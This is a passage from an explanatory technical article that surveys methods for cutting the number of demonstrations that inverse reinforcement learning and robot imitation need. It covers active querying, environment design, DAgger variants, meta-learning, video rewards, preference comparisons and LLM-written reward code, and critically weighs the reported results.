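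Bajgar's group also proved the first upper bound on how many questions such a method needs when the expert makes mistakes. Like Abbeel and Ng's bound, it is far too large to be practical. For 100 cells, four moves and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is more than a trillion questions, while their learner reached the same accuracy with 50.

### What an ideal teacher would show

How close do these rules come to the best possible questions? Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this by computing what a teacher who knows the reward would demonstrate. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each demonstrated action gives inequalities that the weights must satisfy, as each crossing does for w. Their algorithm works as follows:

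1. Find the best policy for the true reward and list every inequality it implies.
2. Remove the inequalities that follow from the others.
3. Generate a run of the best policy from each possible start and note which remaining inequalities it would establish.
4. Choose the run that establishes the most new ones, and repeat until none are left.

This is a set-cover problem, and choosing the largest gain each time is a standard way to approximate the solution. On 9 by 9 grids with eight features, this approach needed an average of 17 demonstrated actions, and the resulting policy was wrong in fewer than 1% of states. An older method, designed to shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped after five to eight actions, and its policies were wrong in 19% to 31% of states.

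A robot can't use this algorithm to choose its own questions, because the first step requires knowing what the robot is trying to learn, but the algorithm works as a benchmark. On 100 random grids, value-at-risk questions came close to the teacher's choices, while entropy questions ended up no better than random ones.

A learner can also gain from knowing that someone is teaching it. A teacher who wanted to convey that black cells are better than white ones would have picked a run that showed it, so a run that doesn't show it is evidence that they aren't better. Brown and Niekum built this inference into an IRL method, which then learned a simulated ball-sorting task from fewer examples. People do choose different demonstrations when they teach than when they simply do a task. But the inference would be a mistake with taxi records, because the drivers weren't trying to teach anyone.

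### Choosing the environment

Choosing states or starting points can't remove the ambiguity that remains when the expert's policy is fully known. For that, the learner needs to see the expert under different dynamics. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment T that solves

max over T, min over π: average loss of π in T,

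where the average is over the rewards that the learner still considers plausible. This is the environment where even the best compromise policy does badly.

One test of the rule used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Using the rule to place walls let the learner locate all three goals after three mazes and six demonstrations. Placing walls at random worked less well, partly because the walls sometimes blocked every goal.

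On harder tasks, most of the benefit came from varying the environments, and choosing them well added less. The table shows scores in new environments after 50 demonstrations, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. All three columns show results from adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier as GAIL does but extracts a reward from it.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
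|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, plain cloning scored 130. The changes to gravity and body shape barely affected which actions were best, so a good policy transferred without any reward.

### Measuring what an environment can teach

Kleine Buening's group gave no guarantee on the number of demonstrations, but Villin and colleagues do, using a measure of how much each environment would reveal. The noisily rational expert with β = 1 and w = 2 is the easiest example. If p is the probability that the expert takes the dry route, a crossing provides information about w in proportion to 4p(1 − p). The table compares the layouts.

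| Steps in dry route | Probability of dry route | Information per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (layout A) | 73% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 (layout B) | 12% | 0.42 |
| 14 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

We learn about as much about w from one crossing in the 8-step layout as from a hundred in the 14-step layout, where the expert almost always gets wet whether w is 2 or slightly more.

In general, this information is the curvature of the optimal value. Let V(θ) be the highest total an agent can achieve in an environment with reward weights θ, including a bonus for randomness that makes the expert noisily rational. The matrix H of second derivatives of V measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to changes in each combination of weights. If the curvature in some direction is zero, as it is for potential shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal anything about that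 direction.

The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used to get H_total. The gain from an environment P is then

g(P) = max over directions v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_total v).

A large gain means that behaviour in P depends heavily on something the learner has hardly measured. The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn.
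2. Fit the reward weights to all the demonstrations so far.
3. Use these weights to compute the gain of every available environment.
4. Ask for the next demonstration where the gain is largest, and return to step 2.

The warm-up is there because the gain depends on the unknown weights. A learner that wrongly believed w was 5 would rate the 14-step layout best, though at w = 2 that layout is nearly useless for measuring w precisely.

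After the warm-up, the imitation gap in the least favourable of the available environments is at most of the order of

d* · d / n,

where n is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments can reveal together, and d* is a related measure that allows for noise. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The gap falls as 1/n because small errors in the reward cost an amount proportional to their square, and those errors shrink as 1/√n. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d. With 1,000 environments that reveal only 20 directions, choosing makes the bound 50 times smaller.

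The guarantee also covers environments outside the available set, but with an extra error if behaviour there depends on something that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations can't remove that error.

### Fivefold savings, with simulated experts

Villin's group tested the method on 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. Choosing by gain without a warm-up took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The two-phase version, which spent a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up after about 60.

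They also trained on sets of ten artificial environments and tested the learned reward in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest imitation gap, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the "similar variety" sets, every pair of environments differed to about the same degree. In the "uneven variety" sets, some environments were much more distinctive than others.

| Method | Similar variety | Uneven variety |
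|---|---|---|
| Choosing by gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing which environments to request demonstrations in is worthwhile when a few of them contain most of the information. When the environments are equally distinctive, cycling through them works nearly as well.

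The warm-up made the final result worse in all of these comparisons. With uneven variety, using a third of the budget for it made the final gap about 8% larger in the new environments, and about 15% larger in the ten training environments, than with no warm-up. One possible reason is that the demonstration from a poor early choice helps correct the learner's estimate. If that estimate of w is 5 and the learner selects the 14-step layout, the expert's short crossing is strong evidence that w is lower.

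The theory nevertheless requires a very long warm-up, which must collect an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the horizon. With these experiments' settings, including runs of 100 steps, this requires more than a billion demonstrations. The 1/n guarantee therefore covers neither version at the sizes tested, and the fivefold saving is an experimental result.

The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner can compute the best policy in every available environment, and that the expert's noise level is known. Assuming the wrong noise level adds an error that more data can't remove. This error grows with the square of the difference between the assumed and true noise levels, so a small difference does little harm.

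A further assumption is that changing the environment takes less time or money than recording another demonstration. This is true in a driving simulator, where adding rain takes one click, and often on a workbench, where someone can move an object or add weight to it. It is false for home robots whose developers pay a few dollars for another recording and far more for another kitchen. In hospitals, nobody can choose the environment.

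### Would a person answer these questions?

All the experts in the maze and artificial environments were computer programs that followed the noisily rational formula exactly. This matters more for active methods because they seek out unusual situations. About a third of the mazes had no reachable goal, and the gain rule often chose them. The simulated expert then wandered evenly around the open cells, which showed that the cells were all equally valuable. A person in such a maze would more likely search for an exit, get annoyed or stop, and the learner would misread any of these reactions.

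Other studies of active IRL have much the same gap. Brown and colleagues steered a simulated car themselves to provide the initial demonstrations, but didn't measure how well people answered the learner's questions. They used synthetic demonstrations to test a robot that learns to set a table. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests active learning with a simulated, noisily rational expert.

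Active learning also needs the expert to be available between rounds of computation, because each question depends on the previous answers. Villin's group offers two ways to ease this requirement. The expert can record a batch of runs in each chosen environment without weakening the guarantee, up to a limit that depends on the task. Alternatively, the learner can choose all the environments in advance. Choosing in advance did nearly as well as choosing one at a time in the artificial environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling through them.

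When the dynamics are unknown, the learner must find out how to reach a state before it can query it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that plans its exploration to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. One version has a guarantee similar to that for a learner that can query any state directly.

### Correcting the learner while it works

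Another way to choose the situations is to let the learner act and have the expert correct its mistakes. The best-known method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), starts by running a cloned policy. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. As this repeats, the data come to cover the states the learner reaches, which addresses covariate shift. DAgger aims to match the expert's performance rather than recover a reward. Foster and colleagues' worst-case results show that asking the expert for these labels doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

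Labelling every state is too much work for a person. The "expert" in DAgger was therefore usually another algorithm, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). Later versions ask for less:

- In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it struggles. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this ties one expert to one robot, and instead calls for help when contact forces differ from those the robot predicted.
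- In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help in unfamiliar states, where several copies of its policy disagree, and in risky ones, where it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. *Physical AI* (2026) describes these approaches as trading coverage and safety against the expert's effort.

Taking over a moving robot is difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that frequent switching between the robot's actions and the expert's can make the arm oscillate, so that it is hard to give a useful correction.

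*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's command with the robot's own to make corrections easier. The person gets more control when the two commands conflict, when the robot is in an unfamiliar state or when the person pushes the controls harder. The test tasks included putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag with a real robot arm. The robot started with 45 demonstrations of each task and received five rounds of corrections, with 15 runs per round. When two of the researchers gave the corrections, the final success rate on both tasks was at least 30 percentage points higher with blending than with HG-DAgger.

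They then analysed sessions with 14 people who had little or no experience of controlling a robot arm. Blending made their sessions faster, though they didn't report finding it easier. With either method, policies trained on the novices' corrections improved less than those trained on the researchers'. Blending beat HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons.

Choosing the right moment for a demonstration therefore doesn't remove the need for a skilled demonstrator. Blended corrections also make it harder to infer a reward, because the recorded movement is partly the robot's own. Attributing all of it to the person would confuse some of the robot's behavior with human preferences.

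## Using related tasks, unlabelled behaviour and video

A learner needs fewer demonstrations from a skilled demonstrator if it has already learned from other recordings what people tend to want. Suppose the wet-room learner has recordings of many people crossing many layouts, and everyone in them had either w = 1 or w = 4. A single crossing of layout A by someone new then determines w exactly, because people with w = 1 take the short route and people with w = 4 take the dry one. Without the earlier recordings, the same crossing shows only whether w is above or below 1.5.

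But if the newcomer's w is actually 2, the learner will conclude from a dry crossing that w is 4. In layout B it will then send the robot along the dry route, which scores 2 points lower than the short one.

### Learning what rewards usually look like

Meta-learning means training on many tasks in order to learn the next one from little data. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to maximum entropy IRL. Their method, MandRIL, looks for a starting point from which a neural-network reward can adapt quickly. It needs two separate sets of demonstrations for every training task, and it repeats three steps:

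1. Adjust the shared starting weights θ to fit the first set: φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ). L₁ is the IRL loss, which is low when the reward makes those demonstrations likely, and α sets the size of the adjustment.
2. Compute the loss of the adjusted weights φ on the second set.
3. Change θ so that this second loss, summed over tasks, goes down.

The starting weights don't have to be a good reward for any task. In simulated houses, they led to success in only 21% of new tasks before the learner adjusted them.

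MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks in the houses and then got five demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded in 52% of the new tasks that involved carrying an object and 91% of those that only involved going somewhere, compared with 42% and 88% for maximum entropy IRL trained from scratch. The paper's overall figures, 77% against 65%, seem to exaggerate the difference, because the mix of tasks that reproduces the other methods' totals would give MandRIL about 72%.

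Demonstrations of other tasks don't automatically help. When Xu and colleagues trained one reward network on all the tasks and then adjusted it to a new task, it did worse than a network trained from scratch. MandRIL saved only a modest number of demonstrations per task. On simulated maps, where the learner had to infer from an aerial picture which objects and terrain the expert preferred, training from scratch caught up with MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL also has to solve every training task repeatedly, so it needs a model of the dynamics in every training environment.

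In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) replaced that model with practice runs. Their method, PEMIRL, describes each task by a variable m, a short list of numbers that might encode the position of a goal. One network estimates m from a single demonstration, and another computes a reward R(s, a, m). The second network could learn an average of all the tasks without using m, so the training objective favours rewards that produce behaviour from which m can be inferred. The demonstrations don't need to be labelled by task.

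In one test, a point had to get round a barrier to reach a goal. After training on 100 goals, PEMIRL was given one demonstration of a new goal and scored −7.4, compared with the expert's −5.2. A meta-learned form of cloning did about as well, at −6.7. Yu's group then moved the barrier to the other side of the maze. The cloned policy still took the old route and scored −28.6, while a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward got round the barrier and scored −9.0. This is evidence for the second goal, a reward that still works when the dynamics change, and it required only one demonstration of the new task.

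One demonstration was enough because the tasks differed so little. Three numbers distinguished one maze task from another, and in a test with a four-legged robot the only two tasks were walking forwards and walking backwards. If a new expert also wanted to avoid puddles, and no training task had involved them, m could not represent that preference.

### Five demonstrations of one task and 2,000 of others

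MandRIL and PEMIRL both need access to the training environments. Liu and Zhang point out that such access can be harder to provide than recorded demonstrations. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but can't easily rebuild those rooms. Their method, MPG, learns from recordings of related tasks and interacts only with the new task's environment.

Part of MPG's reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier like GAIL's that takes one demonstration τ of a task as an extra input. Given τ and a state-action pair (s, a), it estimates the probability d that the pair comes from an expert doing that task. In training, pairs from the same task as τ are positive examples, and pairs from other tasks or from the learner's own practice are negative examples. The classifier has to learn, across many tasks, how one demonstration relates to other ways of doing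 the same task, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on five drawer openings could memorise those five.

A classifier gives little guidance once the robot has strayed so far that everything it does looks wrong. MPG therefore adds a proximity function p(s), which estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest state an expert would visit. Training makes p as large as possible on the states the learner visits, subject to two conditions:

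p(s) = 0 in the expert's states,

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ for every step the learner has taken.

ζ is the penalty for one step, set to 0.001 in the experiments. If the robot has reached an expert's state from some other state in three steps, the conditions limit p at that starting state to 0.003. If it later finds a two-step path, the limit falls to 0.002. The largest p within these limits therefore measures the length of the shortest known path back to an expert's state.

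The combined reward for a step is

R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ [p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)], with λ = 100.

The robot receives a reward of 0.1 for a step towards the expert's states and 1 for behaviour that the discriminator rates as certainly expert. The reward for these steps is almost the same as potential shaping, so the robot gains nothing by wandering off and coming back, and the best behaviour changes little. The shaping is useful because it makes the reward easier to learn from.

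Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks in which the starting positions of the robot or the objects varied. They gave it 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. For opening a drawer, they used five demonstrations of that task and a total of 2,000 of ten other tasks. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| Task | MPG | Best other method |
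|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Stack blocks | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open a drawer | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock a door | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlock a door | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide a plate back | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Open a door | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Pull a lever | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Press a button past a wall | 90.5% | 69.0% |

MPG averaged 81.2%, 24.7 points above the average of the other column. This comparison is demanding because that column uses the best score from nine other methods on each task. The best single method among the nine, a form of cloning that takes a demonstration as an extra input, averaged 40.7%. MPG's lead in locking a door could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its score extends 32 points either way.

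PEMIRL averaged only 11%, but the test put it at a disadvantage. It had to divide a fixed amount of practice among all the training tasks, and unlike MPG, it didn't start from a cloned policy.

Liu and Zhang also tested the method with parts removed. Using either half of the reward alone gave worse results than using both. Without the recordings of related tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the proximity function alone, so most of the discriminator's value came from those recordings. In block stacking, going from two related tasks to four improved the results, but going from four to eight didn't. In lever pulling, extra tasks made almost no difference.

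This approach was less necessary when there were more target demonstrations. With 200, cloning and other standard methods averaged 70% on five tasks, compared with 85% for MPG. At that number, Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage for their method.

MPG addresses only the first goal, matching the expert's performance. Its reward changes along with the policy during training, and the final reward can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. The related recordings must also come from the same robot in the same kind of setting, which rules out most pooled collections.

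### Drivers of unknown quality

Sometimes plenty of recordings show the right task, but nobody knows how good they are. A carmaker might have one drive by an instructor and thousands by ordinary drivers. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to add such unlabelled runs to maximum entropy IRL. Despite its date, the paper cites nothing later than 2013, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method, MESSI, looks for the weights that maximise

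log-likelihood of the expert's runs − λ · penalty,

where the penalty is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of runs, of

similarity of the two runs × (difference in their total rewards)².

Two runs are similar if their feature totals are close. The unlabelled runs are used only to discourage rewards that differ greatly between similar runs, never as good or bad examples.

The main test was a simulated four-lane motorway. The true reward punished collisions and leaving the road, but the expert also kept to the left. One drive doesn't show that the left side is unimportant. Unlabelled drivers who are equally safe on both sides can correct this, because the penalty discourages giving their drives different rewards, which shrinks the weight on the left side.

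With one expert drive and 20 unlabelled ones, MESSI beat ordinary maximum entropy IRL when at least three of the unlabelled drives (15%) came from drivers with the expert's reward. When none did, MESSI did worse than ordinary IRL, and adding more of these drives made it worse still. MESSI's penalty probably causes this harm, because it shrinks the weight on crashes if the unlabelled drivers differ mainly in how often they crash.

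A more obvious approach is to treat each unlabelled run as a demonstration and weight it by its probability under the current reward. This did worse than MESSI for most of training, because early errors in the reward gave the wrong runs more weight, which made the reward less accurate.

The 15% threshold applies to one simulated road. To check whether its own recordings met such a threshold, a carmaker would need someone to judge a sample of them. Those judgements could also serve as a small trusted set or a ranking, which would let the carmaker use the other methods for imperfect demonstrations.

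### Measuring progress from video

Ordinary cloning can't use videos that lack the demonstrator's actions, but IRL can, because a reward may depend only on the states visited. A film of someone crossing the wet room shows every step and every wet cell. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from states alone implicit imitation and describe it as one of the field's most significant recent trends.

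Computing a reward from pixels is harder, especially when the demonstrator's body differs from the robot's. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably scoop them all up at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one by one. The movements differ, but both make progress towards the same result.

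XIRL trains a network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers that reflects how far the task has progressed. It takes a frame from one video, finds the closest match in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video that is closest to that match. It adjusts the network until this last frame tends to be the original one. The reward for a state is the negative squared distance between its numbers and the average of the numbers for the videos' final frames.

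In a simulated sweeping task with four differently shaped agents, Zakka and colleagues could train any one agent using a reward learned from demonstrations by the other three. That agent needed no demonstrations of its own, but the method used 1,000 from each of the others, or 3,000 in total. They also used videos of real people pushing an object to train a simulated robot arm, but had not yet trained a real robot.

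*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress more directly. Its network takes frames u and v from a video of T frames and predicts (v − u)/(T − 1), the fraction of the video between them. During practice, the prediction for each pair of consecutive frames is the reward. The network also trains on pairs in reverse order, so it can give a negative reward for undoing progress even though its training videos show no failures.

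With 100 videos per task, a learner using this reward succeeded almost every time in nine of ten simulated tasks after 200,000 practice steps. The videos showed the same simulated robot, and the learner also received a signal whenever it completed the task. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues instead used one robot video and 20 videos of people. Either kind of video alone gave poor results, but the combination did much better. In these tests, human video could reduce the amount of robot video needed but couldn't fully replace it.

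Time is an imperfect measure of progress. A hand beside a drawer may look the same before it opens the drawer and after it puts something inside. If those moments are four steps and one step from the end, the network will predict about 2.5 steps for both. Giving the network several recent frames at once could, in principle, solve this.

Time also contains little information about trade-offs, such as how many extra steps a person would take to avoid a wet cell, so progress rewards are mainly useful for the first goal.

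### Human video on a real robot

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, reward the movement of objects instead of progress in time. They track points on the relevant object, such as a microwave door, in first-person videos of household tasks from two public collections. A network learns to predict where each point will move next. When the robot practises, the reward for each point is the cosine of the angle between its predicted and actual movement, or zero if the cosine is negative. Opening the door in the right direction therefore earns a reward, whether a hand or a gripper is pulling it. If the person in the video hesitates, only the predictions for that moment get worse, whereas a time-based reward would undervalue everything before the pause.

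For each task, the robot still needed ten teleoperated demonstrations, from which it cloned a policy. It then made 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table shows how often it succeeded. The time-based reward comes from VIP, an older method that also learns from human video.

| Task | Before practice | Object-motion reward | Time-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
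| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse. When the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled anyway, VIP still gave it some reward because the movement looked right. The object-motion reward was zero because the door hadn't moved. The comparison gives the object-motion reward a slight advantage, since VIP is one general model while Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate reward for each task.

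They didn't test whether the practice time would have been better spent on more demonstrations. At 40 demonstrations an hour, an operator could have recorded 40 to 60 more in that time, and a similar increase made a large difference to the ACT policy in Cowling's ball-and-basket task. Someone or something also had to reset the scene after each practice attempt.

It may be possible to learn a reward without any demonstrations on the real robot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) train a model that translates what the learner sees into the expert's visual setting, and use the likelihood of the predicted video as the reward. Using only videos of a simulated expert, the model gave meaningful rewards for images of a real robot. They tested the reward on an existing data set, which is easier than training a real robot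 with it.

### Whether the demand for data has only moved

A sceptic could say that these methods move the demand for data elsewhere without reducing it. MPG needed only five demonstrations of the drawer, but it also used 2,000 of other tasks. Scripted controllers recorded those at almost no cost. If human operators had recorded them at $2 to $4.50 each, they would have cost $4,000 to $9,000, compared with $400 to $900 for 200 demonstrations of the drawer itself.

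For a single new task, the objection is therefore right unless the other recordings already exist. It weakens as the number of new tasks grows. If the background data cut the demonstrations needed per task from 200 to five, then by the eleventh task they have saved at least as much work as they took to collect. Human video has the advantage that people have already recorded a great deal of it for other purposes.

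These methods need less from the expert but more practice by the robot. PEMIRL took 32 million practice steps to learn its maze tasks, about two hours of computation in a simulator. Verghese and Atkeson's robot took about 15,000 steps in its 60 to 90 minutes of practice. At that pace, TimeRewarder's 200,000 steps would take 13 to 20 hours per task. PEMIRL's 32 million would take three to four and a half months without a break, so that much practice is practical only in a simulator.

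Background data also can't show how a new expert differs from everyone in the recordings. The wet-room learner that knew only people with w = 1 and w = 4 misjudged the newcomer after one crossing of layout A. If the newcomer then takes the short route in layout B, the two routes together fit neither group, and the learner can discover its mistake. More recordings of those groups couldn't replace this second demonstration.

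## Replacing demonstrations with judgements, instructions and simulation

The newcomer could correct the learner without crossing layout B, and so wouldn't need to be able to walk or know how to steer a robot. Suppose the robot crosses it twice, once by the short route and once by the dry one, and the newcomer, whose w is 2, says that the short crossing was better. The learner can conclude that 4 + 2w < 10, so w is below 3, the same bound a demonstration would have given.

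Judgements like this one still serve IRL's purpose of inferring what a person wants. Written instructions and simulated practice can save even more human work, but many systems that use them only solve a task someone has already specified.

### Judging the learner's own attempts

Few people can do a backflip, but most can see which of two attempts came closer. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this to teach a simulated robot to do one, by asking people to compare short clips of its attempts. Their method, preference-based reward learning, repeats four steps:

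1. The learner practises with its current policy and records clips.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The learner fits a reward network to all the choices so far, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX.
4. The learner trains on the new reward and returns to step 1.

T-REX's reward stays fixed while the learner practises, but here new comparisons use the learner's latest behaviour. If the learner finds a trick that earns a high reward but looks wrong, the next comparison can correct the reward.

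Comparisons can also reveal what a perfect expert's behaviour never would. In layout A, the expert's crossings showed only that w was at least 1.5. But the robot can show the newcomer the short route and a dry route on which it dawdles for three extra steps. If the newcomer again prefers the short route, w is below 3. Demonstrations in layout A could never provide this upper limit, because no perfect expert would dawdle.

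The drawback is that a comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information. If w lies between 0 and 8, four well-chosen comparisons can narrow it to a range of 0.5. The reward on Abbeel and Ng's grid had 64 unknown weights, and narrowing each one by the same factor would take at least 64 × 4 = 256 comparisons. An expert's run contains a choice at every step, which is partly why a handful of runs was nearly enough to match the expert on that grid, although matching didn't require finding every weight.

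Comparisons therefore reduce the skill required of people more reliably than they reduce the time required. Watching two runs as long as those in Cowling's ball-and-basket task takes 34 seconds, so the 256 comparisons would take almost two and a half hours. At 40 demonstrations an hour, an operator could record nearly 100 in that time. Shorter clips reduce the viewing time, but the robot still has to make all the attempts.

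Judges also make mistakes. A gripper that moves between the camera and a cup can look as if it is holding the cup, and if the judge is fooled, the learner will learn to create that appearance instead of grasping the cup. The paid workers who compared game recordings for T-REX were often wrong too.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Comparisons are least useful at the beginning, when a robot moves at random and neither clip comes near the goal, which is also when demonstrations are most useful. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues therefore developed methods that roughly estimate the reward from a few demonstrations, then choose the comparisons that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

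Combining demonstrations with comparisons doesn't always work. Ogurlu (2024), in *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on cart-pole, a standard problem in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Adversarial IRL needed only two demonstrations from a perfect controller to learn a reward that worked. With a less reliable controller, which averaged 474 points with a standard deviation of 64, the learned rewards were worse, especially with fewer demonstrations. Ogurlu tried to improve these rewards with comparisons, but the final agents did worse than with demonstrations alone. They averaged only about 160 points, whether trained with 20 demonstrations and 100 comparisons or with 60 and 300.

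This was a small student project on one simple task, so it is weak evidence against combining demonstrations with comparisons. The comparisons may have covered only the narrow range of behaviour that an already trained policy produces, and fitting the reward to them may have spoiled what the reward had learned about other behaviour. PAIL, which uses comparisons to decide how much weight each demonstration deserves, did well with few of them. The benefit seems to depend on how a method combines the two kinds of data.

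Developers of language models follow the same order on a much larger scale. They first train a model on answers that people have written, then on people's comparisons of the model's own answers. A doctor can compare two answers about chest pain faster than they can write one. Developers can also choose pairs that differ on an important decision that existing answers may never cover, such as whether to send a patient with milder symptoms to hospital.

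### Rewards written from an instruction

An instruction takes seconds to type, and a language model can turn it into a program that computes a reward. Eureka, an early system of this kind, has the model write reward code from a task description, trains policies with that code, and gives the model the results so it can revise the code.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their system, *HARBOR*, with Eureka and a similar system, REvolve. HARBOR lets the language model inspect how the trained robot behaves and gives the model advice that human engineers wrote beforehand. All three systems had the same language model and the same amount of time. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded in simulation.

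| Task | HARBOR | REvolve | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 93.9% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Grasp an object with a robot hand | 96.7% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

The systems differ greatly only on the first two tasks, which have several stages. On the drawer task, HARBOR and REvolve detected that the robot wasn't lifting the object high enough and was hitting the drawer. Eureka missed these problems and stopped making progress. For stacking, Li and colleagues credit the engineers' advice, which led the model to write a reward in stages, each starting once the previous one was complete. HARBOR therefore still relied on human expertise, though the same advice can be reused for many tasks.

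An instruction leaves out most of the trade-offs that IRL is used to learn. Suppose the newcomer tells the robot to cross the room quickly but try to stay dry. A language model can work out that steps and wet cells matter, but it has to guess how much a wet cell matters relative to a step. If it sets w to 5, the robot will take the dry route in layout B, which is 2 points worse for the newcomer. Counting successful crossings won't reveal the mistake, because the robot reaches the other side by either route.

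The guess reflects what the model has learned about people in general, much like a reward learned from other people's crossings. It is still a useful start, because if the model lists the relevant features correctly, demonstrations or comparisons only need to determine their weights.

Examples can make an instruction more precise. ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, gives a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and repairs programs) control of real robot arms. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, the agent writes its own test of success from a few minutes of video of good and failed attempts. With some human feedback, it also sets safety limits and creates a way to reset the workspace automatically. It then improves the robot's control program by trial and error.

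The project's page, *ENPIRE*, reports a 99% success rate on tasks such as arranging pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* says this measure allows up to eight attempts at each part of a task. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight. ENPIRE's robots adjust after each failure, so their attempts aren't independent, but we still can't tell much from the 99% figure about how often the first attempt works.

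ENPIRE's test of success infers from people which results they accept. But the test only passes or fails an attempt, so it can't measure how much extra time a neater cut would be worth.

### A known reward that is hard to reach

Even a correct reward is of little use if the learner never earns it. A robot that moves at random may try millions of times to hammer a nail without once driving it in. Understanding AI reports that in the 2017 hammering experiment by Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues, training failed when the only reward was for completing the task. It worked after the researchers designed a more detailed reward. Detailed rewards typically give points for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer and picking it up, but they take a lot of work to design and rarely suit another task.

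Adding 25 human demonstrations saved about 44 hours of training. At 40 demonstrations an hour, recording them would take less than 40 minutes, so each minute of demonstrating saved more than an hour of training. Computer time usually costs much less than an operator's time, but at that ratio demonstrating is still worthwhile.

This isn't IRL, because the researchers had already written the reward. But the demonstrations taught good technique, which the reward left out. Without them, the robot held the hammer in an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly.

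Humanoid robots usually need no demonstrations to learn to walk. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated copy of its humanoid by letting it try to walk millions of times, and the resulting policy also worked on the physical robot. According to Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk this way. Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation, because the robot may never succeed by chance and the simulator has to model more of the physics accurately.

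### Multiplying demonstrations in simulation

A simulator can also turn a few demonstrations into many. MimicGen, which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts each part of a demonstration to the object it involves. If someone shows a robot how to pick up a mug and the mug is later 10 centimetres further left, MimicGen shifts the hand's path near the mug by the same amount. It runs the new movement in simulation and keeps it if the robot succeeds. Later methods recombine skills from different demonstrations.

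The copies are useful for cloning but can lead an IRL learner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator with w = 2 takes the dry route in layout A, and a generator adapts this crossing to layout B. The adapted crossing counts as a success because it is dry and reaches the other side, but the demonstrator would have taken the short route in layout B. An IRL learner that treated the copy as a real choice would infer that w is at least 3, and more copies would make this error look better supported.

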